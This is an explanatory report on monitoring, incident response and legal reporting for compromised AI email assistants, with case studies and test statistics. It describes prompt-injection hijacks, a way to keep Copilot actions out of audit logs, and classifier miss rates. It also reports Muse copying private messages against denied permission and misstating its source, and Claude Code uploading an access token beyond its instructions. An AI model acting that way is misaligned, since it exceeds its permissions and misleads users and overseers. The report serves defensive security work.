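A hijacked assistant is hard to detect because it uses a valid token, its normal tools and the user's own identity. Someone who steals a password often logs in from an unfamiliar computer, which the mail provider can notice, but a hijacked assistant sends mail from its usual servers through an application the user approved. To detect the hijacking, the operator has to compare what the assistant did with what the user asked for, so the operator needs to log both.

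### The minimum record

OpenAI advises companies to record who started a task, which assistant carried it out and what the task was. The log should also contain the relevant context and policy, each tool action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. Investigators must be able to match these entries with the company's other security logs.

In this hypothetical log, a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one of the messages contains a prompt injection:

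| Time | Action | Details | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00:02 | User 4417 starts task 81 | "Summarise my unread mail"; assistant version 3.2; policy allows reading and sending | Started |
| 09:00:04 | Mail tool lists unread mail | User's inbox | 14 messages |
| 09:00:05 | Harness passes the messages to the model | Message IDs 1 to 14; number 9 has a new sender | Done |
| 09:00:11 | Mail tool searches old mail | "bank statement" | 3 messages |
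| 09:00:15 | Mail tool sends an email | Outside address; 3 attachments; no approval required | Sent |
| 09:00:19 | Harness shows the summary | User's screen | Delivered |

The 09:00:15 entry is suspicious because the user asked only for a summary. The policy allows sending and people often email attachments, so without the first entry, an investigator could not distinguish this theft from a request to forward three statements to an accountant.

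The 09:00:05 entry helps an investigator find the cause. They would suspect message 9 first because it came from a new sender, but the log doesn't prove that the message's text changed the model's behaviour. To test this, they could run the task many times in a test account, with and without message 9, and compare the results.

The result column shows whether the attack did any harm. If the mail tool had rejected the recipient, the log would show an attack but no theft. Dehghantanha proposes measures that operators can calculate from such records, including an unsafe action rate and the time to contain an attack.

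### Where the records come from

An investigator usually needs several logs, because each covers a different part of the system:

| Log | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | The task, what the model read, which tools it called and why the harness allowed them | Someone using a stolen token elsewhere |
| Gateway | Each attempted action, its destination and the authority behind it | Traffic that avoids the gateway |
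| Endpoint (the computer or phone running the software) | Which programs ran and which files they opened | What happens after data leaves the device |
| Account provider | Which messages or files the token opened or changed | What the user asked for |

The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural place for logging because the assistant's actions pass through it. But comparing the harness log with an account provider's log can reveal what neither shows alone. If the mail provider's log shows a token opening 500 messages and the harness log has no matching requests, somebody else is probably using the token. If both logs show the same unexpected email, the intruder more likely hijacked the assistant.

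Asking the assistant what it did is no substitute for these logs, because the model generates its explanation like any other text. In September 2026, Meta's Muse suggested a column to Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., based on his private text messages. When he asked how it knew about them, Muse replied that it had used push notifications, not the messages themselves. Aten then checked his Mac and found that Muse had been copying messages to Meta's servers and had reached row 187,462 of his message database. He could not tell how many messages it had sent. According to Business Today's *Meta's Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*, Aten had explicitly denied the app permission, and Meta called the access a bug.

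An account provider's log can be detailed. Microsoft records which files and emails Copilot accessed, whether it read or changed them, and whether a policy blocked it. The log also identifies the model's version and flags whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in each item. A value of "false" means only that the detector found nothing. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, so a similar attack might leave the hostile email marked "false". Customers have to turn on logging for other companies' AI applications and pay for it separately.

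### Copilot's missing entries

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that he could reproduce this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee could have used this to read confidential documents before leaving for a competitor.

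Korman came across the flaw while testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that entries could go missing by chance. Another researcher had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August, but told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test run after the fix, in which the log listed the files even though the user had asked Copilot not to include links. This is good evidence that Microsoft closed the gap Korman reported, but the fix doesn't restore the entries that were already missing. If a company finds no record of Copilot opening a file before the fix, it cannot conclude that Copilot never opened it.

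The flaw suggests that the log depended partly on how Copilot presented its answer. It would be safer for the software that fetches a file to write the log entry itself, before the model sees the contents, so that no request to the model could prevent the entry.

Logs also need protection from intruders. Dehghantanha asks whether investigators can trust an assistant's logs after an attack, since the attacker may have tried to hide evidence of it. NebuSec's researchers gained root access to a Muse user's virtual machine, and an attacker with that access could alter any log stored there. Operators should therefore send each log entry to a separate system as it is created, and let the assistant's machine add entries but not change or delete them.

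### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule raises an alert or blocks an action when a stated condition is met. For the hypothetical log, the rule might be "alert if the user asks only for a summary and the assistant sends an email". The Frontier Model Forum describes another rule, which stops assistants from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. This makes it harder to send data out inside a custom address.

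Rules take few resources to run and are predictable, but they catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a failed rule that allowed an email assistant to load images from a Google domain. An attacker could use a form on that domain to collect the contents of dozens of private emails.

Classifiers can recognise attacks that no rule describes exactly. An input classifier checks what the model is about to read for hostile instructions, and an output classifier checks what the model produces. Some developers also look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. All of these methods can miss an attack that is worded in an unfamiliar way, and some detect an attack too late to stop it.

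Salt Labs, a security research team, found both problems in Manus, an AI assistant that can connect to Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email containing a plainly worded hidden instruction. Manus warned the user that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction when a security mechanism stopped it.

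They then disguised the instruction. Manus decoded it, ran the result as code on its server, and only afterwards warned the user. The code was a harmless test, and Salt Labs says the flaw has since been fixed. But if the code had sent out a private email, the warning would have come too late. A log should therefore record separate times for the detection and the action, because an entry with only "attack detected" may describe an attack that worked.

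### Comparing actions with the request

Another method checks whether each proposed action fits what the user asked for. In March 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that does this for Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. The company had kept a log of cases in which the model exceeded its instructions. In one case, the model uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, with no attacker involved. The same check can also catch a hijacked model.

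*Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive the results that tools return. This prevents text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly, but it also leaves the classifier with less information. In an email assistant, a similar classifier could detect that the user never mentioned a recipient, but not whether the address came from a colleague's message or a stranger's.

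gu-log (2026), a blog, summarises Anthropic's test results. The classifier has two stages, and the second removes many of the first stage's false alarms:

| Measure | Number of cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real excessive actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

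The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but the classifier then missed more harmful actions. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A separate test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. A similar test for an email assistant would be to have it delete old newsletters from a folder that also contains receipts.

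Both results may be accurate, because Anthropic's 17% covers excessive actions from real use, while the 81% covers cases chosen to be difficult. A skilled attacker would also choose difficult cases, by making the hostile action look like part of the user's task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that one researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic said the system was working as designed.

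### Watching tokens and planting decoys

Anomaly detection compares a token's use with its usual pattern. An alert might follow if someone uses a token from an unfamiliar server, or to download 20,000 messages in half an hour. Sign-in records can also help. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives an example in which the log shows someone opening Copilot from a device the company doesn't manage.

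This method works better against stolen tokens than against prompt injection. A hijacked assistant uses its token from the usual server, and legitimate use is irregular because people give assistants large jobs at odd hours. A patient thief can also stay below the limit. At 200 messages a day, copying 20,000 messages would take 100 days, and each day's total might look normal.

Decoy data is false information with no legitimate use, such as a fake password in an old email. If someone tries to log in with the password, the operator knows a copy of the email has leaked. Opening the email is a much weaker signal, because the assistant may open it during an ordinary search.

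Decoys are most useful when a thief takes everything. Suppose a mailbox of 20,000 messages contains 10 decoys. A thief who copies 200 messages at random has about a 10% chance of taking at least one decoy. A thief who searches for real password-reset messages may take none. Even when a decoy works, the alert comes after the data has left. Decoys can also confuse the user, for example if the assistant includes a fake bill in its morning summary.

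There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for either method on AI assistants, so operators that rely on one would have to measure the rates themselves.

### Nine true alerts among 10,000 false ones

Because attacks are rare, most alerts are false, which is an even bigger problem when people have to investigate every one. Suppose an operator handles 10 million sessions a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. If its detector catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will produce 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator needs more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days.

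The calculation uses a false-alarm rate per session, but developers often report the rate per action. If the rate is 0.4% per action and a session has 25 actions, about 10% of harmless sessions, or nearly a million a day, would contain at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, though some of those blocks may have been correct.

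A second check that is as accurate as the first and independent of it would keep about 8 of the 9 true alerts and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. An analyst could investigate all 18 in three hours.

But two checks are rarely independent. Both may flag an accountant who sends 300 tax documents in an evening. If both use language models, they may have been trained on similar examples and make the same mistakes. Backslash Security, which sells security software, asks more broadly whether one model can be trusted to guard another.

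The benefit of the second check depends heavily on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes:

| Share of false alerts that the second check repeats | False alerts left | True alerts left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, as if independent | 10 | 8 |
| 5% | 500 | 8 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 |

Anthropic's second stage repeated about 5% of the first stage's false alarms (0.4% divided by 8.5%). This suggests that the middle row is more realistic than the top one, but it doesn't show how independent the stages are, because that also depends on how often the second stage would wrongly flag actions the first stage allows.

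Using different evidence for each check should make the checks more independent. One could scan the text of the session, while the other looks up whether the user has ever written to the recipient. An attacker's wording might get past the first check but can't change the user's past correspondence. The lookup would still miss an attacker who had taken over a friend's account.

The operator could also ask users to review the alerts. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a user would see one unnecessary warning per 1,000 sessions, which is far more manageable than 10,000 alerts a day for a security team. But people are not very good at catching dangerous actions. Hyrax reports a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

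Anthropic has an interest in this result because its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the classifier would replace approval prompts for many customers. People may also be better at judging an email to a stranger than a programming command. But if users caught only 17% of the 9 hijacked sessions the detector flagged, they would stop one or two attacks a day.

### Did Muse leak the bank balances or invent them?

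A Meta employee was using Muse for weather and tide reports when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts. He wrote that he had never shared bank details with it. Other employees received replies to questions they had not asked, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In late September, a member of the team behind Muse said a similar case was a glitch related to hallucination and had been fixed the same day.

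Because a model can invent a figure down to the cent, an investigator would need records from inside the service:

| Record | If Muse invented the balances | If they came from another customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text sent to the model | Contains no such balances | May contain the other customer's data |
| Connector and memory logs | Show no source for the balances | May show data with another customer's ID |
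| Delivery log | Shows the answer going to the right user | May show an answer from someone else's session |
| Other customers' bank data | Any match would be a coincidence | One customer has both balances |

The most useful record is the exact text sent to the model. If the balances appear there, the investigator can trace them to a connector, a stored memory or another session. If they don't, and the delivery log shows that the answer came from the user's own session, Muse probably invented them. This wouldn't rule out a privacy breach, because a model can repeat real information from its training data.

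A fault in a shared part of the service could still mix up two users' answers, even though Muse uses separate virtual machines. Meta attributes many of the messages to hallucination. To convince outsiders, it would have to say which of these records it checked and how many of the reported cases they covered.

### Detailed logs are also a privacy risk

A log of everything the model read is partly a second copy of the user's mailbox. If an assistant reads 50 emails a day, the log will contain more than 18,000 after a year, including some that the user has since deleted. The people who wrote those emails did not agree to have them logged.

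Microsoft's audit log identifies prompts and answers by number instead of including their text. Splunk explains that showing the text to every administrator would violate users' privacy and could let an intruder who took over an administrator's account collect large amounts of company data. Office 365 IT Pros found full Copilot answers in separate compliance records, stored in the user's mailbox.

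The same article describes a legal problem with detailed logs. If a log shows that Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

OpenAI recommends keeping references and records of decisions while minimising private content. Such records can show that the assistant sent message 212 to an outside address, but if the attacker deletes the message, the investigator may never learn what it said. The operator could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each message, which would show whether a surviving copy is the one the assistant sent but could not recover a deleted message.

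False alerts further reduce users' privacy. If analysts open every flagged session in the earlier example, they will read the private data of about 10,000 people a day who were not under attack. A second model could review the sessions first, but OpenAI warns that the evaluation can leak data. The reviewing model may also read the hostile email that hijacked the assistant, so it should have no tools that can send anything out.

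The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy as an open research problem. Until it is solved, an operator could keep references for every session and store the full text separately, encrypted, for a few weeks. Staff would need the user's permission or a second person's approval to open the text, and the system would record each time they did. Keeping the full text only for sessions that a detector flagged would be more private. But if no detector had flagged the session in which Muse reported the bank balances, the text needed to explain them would be gone before the employee complained.

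## What should happen once an assistant or its tokens are compromised?

Switching off a compromised assistant is only the first step, because a thief's copy of its token may still work, a job it scheduled may run the next morning, and a false note in its memory will still be there when the operator switches it back on. OpenAI counts any failure or misuse that could plausibly cause an unauthorised effect as an incident, so the response can begin before anyone has proved a theft.

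### The order of work

For an email assistant, the response might run as follows:

| Step | What it involves | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the work | Pause the task, its queue and its scheduled jobs | Operator, or the user if the app has a stop button |
| Revoke authority | Cancel access tokens and refresh tokens | Account provider, when the operator, employer or user asks |
| Contain the connector | Switch off the mail link for everyone who may be affected | Operator or account provider; an employer for its own staff |
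| Preserve evidence | Copy logs, memory and working files | Operator and account provider, each for its own records |
| Find what the intruder read or changed | Match the assistant's requests with the mailbox's access records | Operator and account provider together |
| Repair | Remove planted notes, mail rules and file shares; change exposed passwords | Operator for the memory; user or employer for the accounts |
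| Restore access | Make a new, narrower grant | User or employer, once the operator has fixed the flaw |
| Learn | Turn the attack into a permanent test | Operator |

No one party can do all of this alone, because the operator and the mail provider each hold only part of the record, and the user can withdraw the grant but can't inspect the operator's servers.

Stopping a compromised assistant carelessly can destroy evidence. Deleting its virtual machine also deletes its working files and anything the harness had not yet logged. It is better to disconnect the machine from the network, pause it and copy its contents. The operator should also save the list of active tokens before cancelling them, because that list shows which accounts to check.

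Some of the early steps can be automated. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment measures that staff have approved in advance, and leave ambiguous or serious incidents to people. Dehghantanha describes a quarantine in which the assistant's tools only simulate their actions while investigators preserve the session. Because most alerts are false, the choice of automatic measure matters. An operator with 10,000 false alerts a day could pause outgoing mail in each flagged session without much harm, but if it revoked the grants behind those sessions, 10,000 people a day would have to reconnect their mailboxes unnecessarily.

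### Why stopping is not revoking

Stopping ends a process on the operator's servers. Revoking changes what the account provider will accept. Suppose an attacker copies a one-hour access token shortly after the provider issues it:

| Time | Event | What the attacker can do with the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The provider issues the token | Nothing yet |
| 10:02 | The attacker copies it | Use the mailbox from another computer |
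| 10:05 | The operator stops the assistant | Use the mailbox as before |
| 10:20 | The operator has the provider revoke the token | Nothing if the mail service checks for revocation; otherwise the same as before |
| 11:00 | The token expires | Nothing |

Whether revoking the token at 10:20 takes effect immediately depends on how the mail service checks tokens. Some services check a token with its issuer each time someone presents it, so they reject a revoked token immediately. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time. This is faster, but the copy works until it expires at 11:00. The attacker has 55 minutes after the assistant stops, which is enough to copy a large mailbox.

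An attacker with a stolen refresh token can continue past 11:00 by using it to get new access tokens. Some refresh tokens, such as Google's, work only with the operator's own credentials, but someone who broke into the operator's servers may have those too. The operator then has to replace its credentials and have the provider revoke the users' tokens. A credential broker can refuse to issue anything further, but OpenAI warns that responders must still deal with the tokens already issued.

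Revoking a token without stopping the assistant is also not enough. The assistant may have read bank statements before the provider cancels the mail token, and it can still send their contents out through a web search or another connector.

The operator has to separately cancel any work the assistant has handed to another service. Suppose a hijacked assistant told a travel service at 10:03 to buy a ticket at noon. The travel service has the order and the means to charge for it, so neither stopping the assistant nor revoking its mailbox token will prevent the purchase. Scheduled jobs cause a similar problem inside the operator's system. If the attacker got the assistant to set up a daily email at 07:00, the harness will start a new session the next morning and request a new token for it. The operator has to freeze the queue and the schedule, then confirm with each outside service that it has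 cancelled any delegated work.

### What a restart leaves behind

A hijacked assistant may have changed the user's accounts in ways that outlast its access. With permission to change mail settings, it could create a rule that forwards every message from the bank to an outside address. The mail provider applies such rules itself, so the forwarding continues after the provider revokes the assistant's token. Access granted through a shared folder or a newly connected application also continues.

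Responders should list every rule, share and connected application that appeared after the earliest possible date of the compromise, save a copy of the list, and then remove the malicious ones. The user has to help identify them, because if the assistant created 12 mail rules and the user asked for only 11, the provider's records may look the same for all 12.

Nobody can recall an email once it has reached an outside mailbox, and deleting the copy in the sent folder only removes evidence. The user can make some stolen information less useful by changing passwords, replacing a bank card or warning their accountant about a possible impostor, but these steps don't help if a medical letter was stolen.

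Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the incident. To come close, they need the same model version, instructions, memory and tool results. Dehghantanha recommends recording the versions of prompts, policies and tool descriptions for this purpose. When investigators rerun the incident, they should replay saved tool results and keep the real tools disconnected, because a hostile web page may have changed since the attack and a live mail tool could repeat the theft.

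Even a careful replay, repeated with and without the suspect email, shows only how often the attack succeeds. The email could still be the cause even if the theft never recurs.

### Choosing a clean copy of the memory

Restarting the assistant or replacing its token does not fix a poisoned memory. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the memory, but first has to work out which copies are clean.

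In the earlier example, an email gave a false address for the user's accountant. Suppose the assistant sends tax papers to that address on 30 June, and the operator has 90 nightly snapshots of the assistant's memory. If the false note stayed in the memory after the harness saved it, the operator can find when it first appeared by checking the middle snapshot, discarding half the range and repeating. Within seven checks, the operator finds that the note first appears in the 14 May snapshot.

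The snapshot of 13 May doesn't contain that note, but it could contain another one, such as an instruction to trust the sender. Mail records show that the attacker's address first wrote to the user on 2 May. If the assistant saves four notes a day, the operator has these choices:

| Starting point | Why it might be clean | What could still be wrong | Notes missing on 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
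| 13 May | It lacks the known false note | The attacker may have planted something else earlier | 192 |
| 1 May | The attacker had not yet written from the known address | The attacker may have used another address before | 240 |
| Empty memory | It contains no notes at all | The attacker's emails are still in the mailbox | All |

Going back to 1 May seems the better choice, because it removes 12 more days of possible poisoning and loses only 48 more notes. Starting with an empty memory makes sense if the operator can't establish the earliest date the attack could have begun, or if the assistant had learned little worth keeping.

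The operator can save some of the 240 notes if the harness recorded each note's source when saving it. Suppose 180 notes record things the user typed, and 60 came from emails and web pages. The operator could restore the 180 and ask the user to review the other 60, which would take ten minutes at ten seconds each. The user should also review notes that condense a long conversation, since they may mix the user's words with someone else's. Some of the 180 could be bad too, if the user repeated the false address after reading it in one of the assistant's summaries.

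Restoring an old snapshot also brings back notes the user has since deleted, so the operator has to delete them again. The operator should keep the snapshots, like the logs, where the assistant's machine cannot alter them.

Testing a restored memory is worthwhile but not very conclusive. For example, a planted note about the user's accountant may have no effect until the user mentions tax, so a week of normal behaviour doesn't show that the memory is clean.

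### Published response plans

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It bases an incident's severity on the harm done and the harm still possible, including whether other assistants may be exposed. It also wants companies to document what must happen before an assistant can resume work, and to hold drills before giving an assistant broad autonomy. The drills should include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

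The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, released its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* argues that traditional response plans were not designed for systems that act with varying degrees of independence. *Incident Response*, a reading list for security staff, describes the framework's separate playbooks for prompt injection, memory poisoning, stolen infrastructure credentials and other attacks. Each playbook covers detection, triage, containment and removal of the cause.

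A playbook for one type of attack can be more specific than a general response sequence. For example, a playbook for memory poisoning can include a search for planted notes, which would waste time after a simple token theft. But responders have to know the type of attack to choose the right playbook, and early diagnoses are often incomplete. An operator probably needs a general sequence for the first hour and specialised playbooks after that.

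In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. They did not rank them among the ten most important.

### Can the model repair its own damage?

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested whether a language model could carry out much of the response itself. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response. It works inside the harness and relies on short rules, each with three parts:

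- The trigger names a tool, such as one that runs code.
- The check describes an incident in plain English, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory".
- The remedy tells the model what to do, for example to delete the copy and look for other exposed files.

After each tool call, the harness finds the rules for that tool. The model examines the current state of the system and decides whether an incident they describe has occurred. If one has, the model carries out the remedy with its normal tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future tasks.

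Xiao and colleagues tried AIR on a coding assistant, a simulated household robot and an assistant that uses a web browser. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of the risky tasks caused no incident, because the model refused them or couldn't complete them. These are the totals across the paper's risk categories, with percentages of all incidents:

| Result | Coding | Household robot | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
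| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Actual incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Contained and repaired | 122 of the 122 counted | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Prevented from recurring | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |

The coding repairs look perfect because Xiao and colleagues excluded 18 of the 25 risk categories, including many where nobody could undo the harm. One excluded category was posting sensitive files online, the closest to an email assistant's worst failure. The browser results are the most relevant to email, but they cover only 47 incidents. If those were a random sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 83% to 98%.

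AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The browser assistant completed only 8 of those 35, so the test provides little evidence about longer, successful sessions. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

Repair instructions written in advance helped the browser assistant recover from incidents. When Xiao and colleagues removed the remedies from the rules and let the model work out its own repairs, the assistant's success rate on detected incidents fell from 98% to 77%. People wrote the rules for the main test. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, detection fell to 89% for the browser assistant and 85% for the coding assistant, and some of the remedies were impossible, such as restoring a permanently deleted file.

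The new blocking rules also appeared to work. In a sample of 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. But each round used the same tasks, so this shows only that the rules blocked attacks the system had already seen, and reworded attacks might still succeed.

AIR has a more basic weakness as a defence against hijacking, because the model that caused the incident also has to detect and repair it. A planted instruction that caused the model to forward an email might also lead it to classify the forwarding as safe. AIR also checks an action only after it has finished. The browser assistant took about 12 seconds to recognise an incident and another 26 to respond, which would be too late to recall a forwarded email.

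One of the example remedies could hinder an investigation. Under the rule, the assistant deletes a phishing email after opening it, but that email is the best evidence of what happened. Moving it to a quarantine folder would be safer.

The test did not include stolen tokens or poisoned memory. AIR runs only inside the assistant's own loop, so it could not have detected a thief using a copied token elsewhere. It is better suited to catching an assistant's mistakes quickly than to replacing the outside controls that responders need after a break-in.

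### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat tool that companies connect to their email and customer records. The Record describes it as an AI chatbot company that Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had acquired the year before. Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

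Between 8 and 18 August, the intruders used those tokens to take data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft issued an alert on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, and said it had cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce. Salesloft also cancelled the access and refresh tokens, according to OffSeq's *OSINT*, which reproduces Google's advisory.

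At that point Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Salesforce were unaffected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) corrected this on 28 August and advised Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. The intruders had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, Google's accounts for organisations. Google then revoked the email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

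At least 19 days passed between the first known misuse of the email tokens and their revocation. Revoking them on 20 August would not have prevented the theft on 9 August, but it would have ended access through them eight days earlier. Drift's cloud environment held tokens for several services, so once someone had broken into it, it was safer to assume that all of them had been stolen. Revoking them all would have interrupted service for customers whose tokens were safe, but those customers could have reconnected.

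Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that Salesloft worked with the security firm Mandiant to remove the intruders and strengthen both products. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account. Without that explanation, customers had less reason to believe it couldn't happen again.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Context.ai offered an online workspace where AI could create documents and act in a user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) says the company found and stopped an intruder in its cloud environment in March 2026. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer, and shut down the environment and the product. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February, but the company's statement does not confirm that date.

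On 19 April, Context.ai learned from Vercel, a web hosting company, that the intruder had probably stolen users' tokens before the shutdown. One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" on the permissions screen. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings had apparently let the employee grant this access to its Google Workspace.

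Vercel (2026) says the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. Developers often keep database passwords and other secrets in these settings. The intruder could read the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive".

The published times for the two cases are incomplete:

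| Stolen tokens | Known theft or misuse | Discovery | Revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift to Salesforce | Misuse from 8 to 18 August 2025 | Announced on 20 August | 20 August |
| Drift to Google email | Misuse on 9 August 2025 | Confirmed on 28 August | After the confirmation |
| Context.ai to Google Workspace | Theft in or before March 2026 | Context.ai learned of it on 19 April | No published date |

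If Context.ai shut the environment down by the end of March, it took at least 19 days to learn about the stolen tokens. Closing the product did not by itself cancel the permission the employee had given at Google. Neither company has said when the intruder used the token, so it isn't clear whether revoking every user's token in March would have protected Vercel, but it would have prevented any later use.

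Vercel first contacted a limited group of customers, then searched its logs more broadly and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after publishing its first findings. It told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting their projects, because deleting a project does not revoke its secrets, and a stolen database password would still open the database.

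The intruders stole tokens from a supplier, as they could have from a calendar app, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had to deceive a language model. Most of the lessons therefore apply to any software with delegated access. Organizations should know which tokens exist, revoke all of them after a break-in, and limit what employees can grant. AI made the Context.ai theft worse indirectly. People connect an assistant so that it can work across their applications, which gives them a reason to choose "Allow All" that they wouldn't have with a calendar app.

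A prompt injection would also be harder for other organisations to look for. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application, so any Workspace administrator could search for it and revoke its access. An injected email has no fixed identifier, because the attacker can reword it for each victim. An operator that wants to warn others has to describe what the assistant read, what it then did and which control failed.

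## Who must be told about an incident, and what must the report contain?

An operator's duty to tell anyone depends on what happened. It may have found a flaw with no known exploitation, learned that attackers are exploiting one, or confirmed that someone reached personal data. In December 2026, these are the main duties for an assistant offered in the European Union:

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
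| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw with no known exploitation | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a covered product | Manufacturer | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, 14 days after a fix for the final report |
| The same | Manufacturer | Affected users | No fixed number of hours |
| Exposure of personal data, with some risk to people | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
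| Exposure of personal data, with a high risk to people | Controller | The people affected as well | Without undue delay |
| Exposure of personal data at a processor | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay |

The manufacturer is the company that markets the software under its own name. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The operator of a consumer assistant is usually both manufacturer and controller. When an employer provides the assistant to its staff, the employer is usually the controller, with the operator as its processor.

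### When attackers are exploiting a flaw

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers file once, through a shared platform, and the response team that receives the notice passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents, which, according to TechTarget, include events that compromise sensitive data or run malicious code in a product.

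Whether the Act covers a hosted assistant depends on how people use it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's non-binding guidance, which usually excludes software that runs remotely if users merely access it. But a phone or computer app is a product, and the Act also covers any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs for one of its functions. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* gives the example of the cloud service behind a smart thermostat's app. An assistant that people use only in a browser therefore seems exempt from the duty, but one with its own phone app, like Muse, probably isn't, even though most of the processing happens on the operator's servers.

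The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. It is unclear from the definition whether each reworded attack is a new vulnerability or another way to exploit the same one. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available, so an operator could presumably block the route the data took and file its final report even though the model still follows planted instructions.

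The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, which means having "a reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that a customer complaint or a press report can make the manufacturer aware. An operator with poor logs may take longer to become certain, and so have more time to report.

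### When someone reaches personal data

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main law on personal data. Its definition of a breach includes destroying, losing or altering data through a security failure, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. A hijacked assistant that deletes an inbox has therefore caused a breach even if no data leaks.

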